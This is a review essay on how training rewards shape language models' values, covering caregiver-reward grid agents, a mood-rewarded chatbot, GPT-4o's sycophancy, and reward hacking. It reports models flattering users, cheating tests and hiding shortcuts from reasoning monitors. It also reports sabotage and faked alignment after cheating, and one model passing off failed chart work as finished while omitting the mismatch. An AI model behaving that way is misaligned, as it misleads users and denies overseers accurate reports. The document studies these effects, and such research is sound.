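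Even unrelated training can weaken a value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an instruction-tuned Llama model on documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers about animals. After both models were trained on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent. The first comparison was uneven because the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents after instruction tuning, whereas Tice's team added theirs before. This difference may help explain why the effect faded.

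One effect did last through further instruction tuning. The animal documents never mentioned people, but they made the model more compassionate towards people than documents about urban density did. Millidge's account predicts this kind of spread, because concern for animals and concern for people are closely related concepts.

### Different training for the same base model

The second test holds the base model fixed and varies the reward. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 in *Value Drifts*. They asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

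The worked examples had a large effect. When the researchers trained Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. Copies of one model can therefore come to answer differently, as we would expect under all three readings. The speed of the WildChat change fits the cultural and imitation readings better, since a learner with no views on immigration would probably need longer to acquire them.

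Preference training usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so training on them does little to shift the model from one value to another. When they built a dataset with a clear contrast, preference training reshaped the model's values.

Reward training still produced some sizeable changes. On the same standard dataset, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, but by only 1 with DPO. Pope expected changing the optimiser to matter much less than changing the data. Switching between these algorithms is a bigger change than swapping optimisers, because they differ in how they turn preferences into a training signal, but the result shows that the same preferences can produce different values in the same model.

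*Geometry of Values* (2026) shows how easily one model can be made to favour either of two competing values. The researchers trained small models on two-option moral dilemmas and recorded how the weights changed. They then removed the part of the change that came from learning to follow instructions. Adding the rest to a model made it favour one value over another, and subtracting it reversed the preference. With a three-billion-parameter model, this usually kept at least 96 per cent of the performance of full training. This flexibility is unsurprising if the model learned from people on both sides of the dilemmas, whether it absorbed their culture or copied their behaviour.

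## What happened when social rewards were tried

The preference data in most of those experiments rewarded several qualities at once, such as clarity, accuracy and politeness. A few research teams and companies have used a narrower signal, either a caregiver's approval, a user's mood or a click on a thumbs-up button. The simplest case is an agent that was never trained on text, because it has no habits of kindness learned from human writing for the reward to strengthen.

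### A caregiver who leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, asked why children keep behaving as their parents taught them when the parents aren't there. Their learner starts from random weights and moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles by turning in place or stepping forward. Its only source of reward is a caregiver, who gives it 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its reward.

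While the caregiver is present, the agent learns to reach the green square almost as efficiently as possible. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, and as the agent keeps learning, its performance soon drops to zero. Any ordinary reinforcement learner would do the same. A four-step trip used to earn a net reward of 0.22 (0.4 minus 0.18). Without the caregiver, the same trip loses 0.18, so the agent does better by staying where it is.

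The researchers then gave the agent a second network, which they call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the state of the grid and the agent's move. After the caregiver leaves, its predictions replace the missing reward. The agent's total reward is:

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

- R_e is the reward from the environment, which here is only the cost of stepping forward.
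- R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the internal network's prediction of it.
- P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent.

With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also learn in new surroundings. In one test, agents raised with one obstacle later faced five. An agent that kept learning from its internal reward did about as well as one that still had a caregiver, and better than one that had stopped learning. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this might work because judging whether one move deserves a reward is easier than planning a whole sequence of moves, so the judgment may carry over to a new grid before the plan does.

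The internal reward failed when the network was trained on too little feedback from the caregiver. With a twelfth of the data, the network made mistakes that the agent learned to exploit. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose but the agent reached fewer green squares, because it had learned to go round in loops that the network scored well. Each doubling of the feedback cut the network's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner apply this result to childhood, arguing that a learner is ready for independence when further improvement in its internal reward no longer justifies the feedback needed.

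The internal network resembles the learned predictors that, in Byrnes's theory, let a person feel an absent friend's disapproval. But it responds only to the grid and the agent's move, so it is still a behaviour-based reward. The agent can't escape this reward by acting in secret, though it can exploit the network's errors. The researchers' model explains how the effects of approval could outlast the person who gave it, but they assumed a learner that values social reward from the start.

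### Helping another agent

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also rewarded helping. A boulder blocks a second agent's only path to the green square, and the learner can carry the boulder away. The caregiver rewards the learner when the other agent reaches the square. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver leaves. The ordinary learner then stops helping, while the one with an internal reward keeps clearing paths in grids it hasn't seen before.

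The timing of the reward affects what the agent learns. A parent would probably praise the learner as soon as it moved the boulder, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that their agent would then learn to treat moving boulders as the goal. A child can usually tell that the boulder mattered because of the friend behind it, and a pretrained model might well infer the same from stories in which one person clears a path for another.

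Nothing in this task corresponds to sympathy. The learner helps because the caregiver rewards the result, and it would learn to trap the other agent just as readily if the caregiver rewarded that. An empathy signal would tie the learner's reward directly to its partner's state. For example, if each agent has an energy level, the learner's reward could be the change in its own level plus *w* times the change in its partner's. Handing over food that lowers the learner's level by 2 units and raises a hungry partner's by 5 then increases the learner's reward whenever *w* is above 0.4. A learner that can read its partner's energy level but has a *w* of zero has no reason to share. This is a programmable version of Byrnes's point about the man in the queue.

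A coupling like this needs no caregiver, so it doesn't stop when one leaves. But it would share a weakness of human sympathy, because if *w* applied only to partners in view, the learner could improve its reward by turning away from a starving partner.

### Rewarding a chatbot for a better mood

A pretrained model can take on a social task that the grid agent couldn't begin, such as talking to someone who is upset. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a project at the Chinese company Tencent, rewarded a chatbot for improving the mood of a simulated user. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. Training works like this:

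1. The simulated user opens the conversation, and the chatbot replies.
2. The simulator works out how the reply would make this person feel, changes a mood score between 0 and 100, and answers in character.
3. The conversation continues for up to ten turns, or until the mood score falls to zero.
4. The final mood score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole conversation.

This is closer to sympathy reward than to approval reward, although the instructions blur the difference a little by telling the chatbot to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

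The researchers started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and used 500 scenarios on topics like academic stress and quarrels. Their best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average final mood score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations ending at the top of the scale | 2% | 42% |
| Conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average final mood score in everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
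| Maths problems | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Writing code | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The chatbot came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that scored 82.4 on the same test, and its other abilities hardly changed. Wang and colleagues credit the reward, because the starting model had no special training in emotional support. But the model could still have learned from ordinary web text, which is full of people consoling each other, and a model that has read such text needs far less reward than one that has to learn consolation from scratch. If the formula for reward training applied exactly and only complete success counted, β times the reward difference would have to be about 3.6 to raise the success rate from 2 to 42 per cent. For a behaviour that started at one reply in a million, it would have to be about 13.5 to reach 42 per cent.

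The training changed the chatbot's manner as well as its score. It went from mostly trying to solve the user's problem to mostly empathising, moving from −4.5 to about +4 on a scale from −5 (solving problems) to +5 (empathising). It praised users more, and it tried to identify their underlying feelings about eight times as often. It still rarely gave advice, but when it did, the advice began to improve the simulated user's mood instead of lowering it. Versions that didn't reason in writing tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

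Less advice may be right for someone who wants to be heard, but not for someone about to miss the deadline to appeal an eviction. If both feel better at the end of the conversation, the reward doesn't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't measure what happens afterward.

Training the chatbot with harsher simulated users gave worse results. These users accepted 33 per cent of the chatbot's approaches, compared with 52 per cent for the ordinary ones, and revealed less about what they felt. A chatbot trained with them scored 66.4 on the usual test if it reasoned in writing, and 19.8 if it didn't. It also did worse than the original version when both faced harsh users. Wang and colleagues suspect that harsh users gave it too few successes to learn from. That is a mild form of the cold start problem, and it fits the view that reward mostly selects among things a model can already do.

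The main weakness of the experiment is that DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the chatbot may partly have learned what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. Wang and colleagues show that longer replies don't explain the gains. Their benchmarks wouldn't reveal whether the chatbot had become more willing to flatter people or to keep bad news from them.

### Thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT

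OpenAI tried something closer to approval reward on real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Similarly, in the invented example of the short-story chatbot, raising the reward for flattery from 1 to 1.5 triples the flattery, although the base model stays the same.

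A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records what a user thinks of a reply shortly after reading it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had put too much weight on this kind of short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A man who tells a friend that a hopeless business plan is brilliant may be thanked at first, then lose the friendship when the money runs out. Some flatterers lose approval in this way, but users rate a chatbot's reply long before such consequences appear.

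OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they also relied on approval. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode gives some reason to doubt that norms learned from text will hold by themselves, since GPT-4o's training text certainly included people's disapproval of flatterers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. It also doesn't help decide between the three readings, because all of them allow for more flattery when flattery is rewarded more.

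### A penalty on written reasoning

Byrnes argues that human approval reward works as well as it does because it responds to thoughts. It seems developers could copy this in models that reason in writing, by penalising a model whenever its reasoning contains a dishonest plan. Google has examined a training run that put similar pressure on a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61 per cent less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the training signal no longer depended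 on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused it to mention them less.

If the 26 per cent reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 unmentioned. The model would have discussed only slightly fewer, 80 instead of 89, but in far fewer words. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have thought it was going well.

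OpenAI had found much the same thing earlier. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay critical of the company, describes experiments in which models were rewarded for cheating and punished for reasoning openly about it, and learned to cheat in ways that a monitor reading their reasoning missed.

These results can be explained by the model's ability to work things out in its internal activity without writing them down. Penalizing the text is therefore like reading a child's diary and punishing the child for what they wrote. The child may behave better, but it is easier to leave things out of the diary. In Byrnes's account of the brain, by contrast, the predictors behind approval reward connect directly to the concepts a person is thinking with. People can still avoid some of the discomfort, such as by changing the subject or telling themselves that everybody does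 it, but they can't plan a theft in full without the idea of theft reaching those predictors.

So the Google result is evidence against one crude imitation of approval reward, but much weaker evidence against a signal that could respond to the thinking itself. Developers might get closer to such a signal by monitoring a model's internal activity. But if they trained the model against the monitor, the same pressure could push the plan into activity the monitor didn't cover.

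### When models earn reward for cheating

The model in Google's run was learning both to take shortcuts and to hide them. If Byrnes's dilution argument is right, such training will also wear away the kindness a model copied from people. The most direct evidence comes from coding tasks with flawed tests.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat, then rewarded it for passing tests in coding tasks that Anthropic uses. The model learned to cheat, and in evaluations quite unlike the coding tasks, it also became more willing to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious people and fake good behaviour.

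Three measures worked against this spread: stopping the model from cheating, giving it varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is the most revealing for the comparison with human development, because the model can still take the shortcut and earn the reward, but doing so no longer counts as cheating. Similarly, a pupil who looks up the answers with the teacher's permission has done nothing wrong and has no reason to start thinking of herself as a cheat.

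We would expect this result from Millidge's account. If the reward reinforces "cheating", its effect can spread to sabotage and deceit, but if it reinforces "doing what the instructions allow", that spread is much less likely. The result is hard to reconcile with the view of the model as a newborn, because a newborn wouldn't know what cheating was.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the work with openly available models and tools. The models regularly learned to cheat, but they became seriously misaligned on only some of the tests. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* adds a case of cheating without serious misalignment. A comment on that work quotes a result from OpenAI, whose model showed no misaligned behaviour on some of Anthropic's tests. That model had rarely succeeded in cheating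 during training.

On this evidence, outcome reward sometimes erodes a model's character when it rewards what people regard as cheating, but not merely because it is outcome reward. That is enough to support Byrnes's argument as long as developers keep using flawed tests. Models are good at finding the flaws. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which nearly all the models learned to exploit flaws in their training without any prompting. Some found a trick by chance, such as grading their own work generously or following a rule only in certain contexts, and used it more after it earned a reward.

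Developers have also become better at closing the loopholes that models exploit. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If more outcome reward always made models more ruthless, we would expect them to cheat more.

These studies test for cheating, sabotage and deceit. They don't show whether a model has become curter with a nervous beginner, or less inclined to mention that a user's plan would inconvenience the neighbours. Everyday considerateness might fade earlier or later than honesty about code. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common, and it could be applied to considerateness.

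### When nobody seems to be checking

The 2026 study *Why do models task game* looked at whether a model's honesty depends on its beliefs about oversight. In one task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart on a web page load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how the chart looked. It was to mark the work as ready if it succeeded, or leave it as a draft and undo its changes if it failed. Most models succeed about one time in three. The model could see from the project's notes that the automatic check on speed and appearance was not working.

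The researchers found that beliefs about oversight can cause the model to pass off failed work as finished. In one run, the model noticed twice that the check was missing and decided each time not to exploit this. It then undid all its work and started over. The version it submitted loaded in 143 milliseconds but matched only 7.7 per cent of the original picture, and its description of the changes did not mention the mismatch. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs, and the researchers do not say how much task gaming such beliefs explain.

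The run reads like a person eventually giving in to temptation, which fits the imitation reading, on which a model's failures should resemble human ones. The norm had some force, since the model followed it several times when it expected to get away with breaking it, and a learner that cared only about appearing to follow the rules would have had no reason to do that.

The same reasoning sometimes leads to obedience. OpenAI describes a model that was told not to use code for a calculation. The model reasoned about whether anyone could know, concluded that a monitor would see the code, and decided to comply. From the outside, this looks the same as obeying out of respect for the instruction.

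Written reasoning doesn't always reveal the motive either. *Why do models task game* found that models often misrepresent their work without any sign of a plan to deceive. The reasoning typically contains something like "Let me summarize what I've done", and a misleading summary follows. The researchers can't tell how much of this is intentional deception and how much is a habit that happens to mislead.

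### The two kinds of learner compared

When social reward stops, the grid agent loses its good behaviour unless it has an internal reward to replace the caregiver's. A finished chatbot keeps its behaviour simply because its weights no longer change. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare their internal reward to the reward model that developers train on people's ratings, and the two play similar roles during training. If a finished chatbot went on learning from task rewards alone, it would be in the same position as the grid agent after the caregiver left, but with many more learned habits at risk.

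The learners also differ in how they find out that nobody is checking. The grid agent has to discover it through many unrewarded trips, while DeepSeek v4 Pro read it in the project's notes and could act on it within the same task. Pretraining therefore makes a model quicker to see a chance to cheat, but also gives it reasons not to that the grid agent never had.

The only competing reward in the navigation task is the penalty for walking, which was enough to end the agent's visits to the green square once approval stopped. An accurate internal reward of 0.4 offsets that penalty for trips of up to eight steps. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner didn't test a stronger competing reward, such as one for leaving the boulder where it was. In pretrained models, rewarding cheating sometimes affected behaviour in unrelated situations. The grid agent has no concept of cheating through which such a change could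 spread.

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, came closer to giving both kinds of learner the same reward. They rewarded a model for being understood, as a small child is rewarded when it manages to ask for a drink. A small language model called T5 summarises a passage for a listener, a second model with fixed weights, which answers a question using only the summary. The closer the answer is to the correct one, the higher T5's reward.

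The researchers tried this with one T5 that started from random weights and another that had already been extensively pretrained. The first was trained to predict text from a 70-million-token dataset before the game began, but its reward didn't rise in any of four runs, and it soon produced nonsense. The pretrained model learned to get more reward, partly by writing longer summaries, which grew from about half the length of the passage to over 70 per cent. When the researchers penalised length heavily, it dropped small grammatical words, much as toddlers do. Its grammar didn't improve in either case.

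The contrast is suggestive, but several things besides pretraining could explain it. The researchers tuned the learning algorithm's settings on the pretrained version and used different data for the two versions. The first version had also been trained on a good deal of text before it received any reward, so unlike the grid agent, it wasn't learning from scratch. Also, a listener can understand a speaker without feeling better or thinking more highly of them.

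None of these experiments gives the same sympathy or approval reward to both a pretrained model and an agent that starts from random weights, and it is hard to see how one could do so fairly. The untrained agent can't say anything that would cheer up a simulated user, so it would hardly ever earn the reward. A pretrained model may already understand a task simple enough for that agent, such as moving a boulder, from its description. Researchers could teach the untrained agent enough language to hold a conversation, but only with human text, and the comparison needs an agent that hasn't learned from any.
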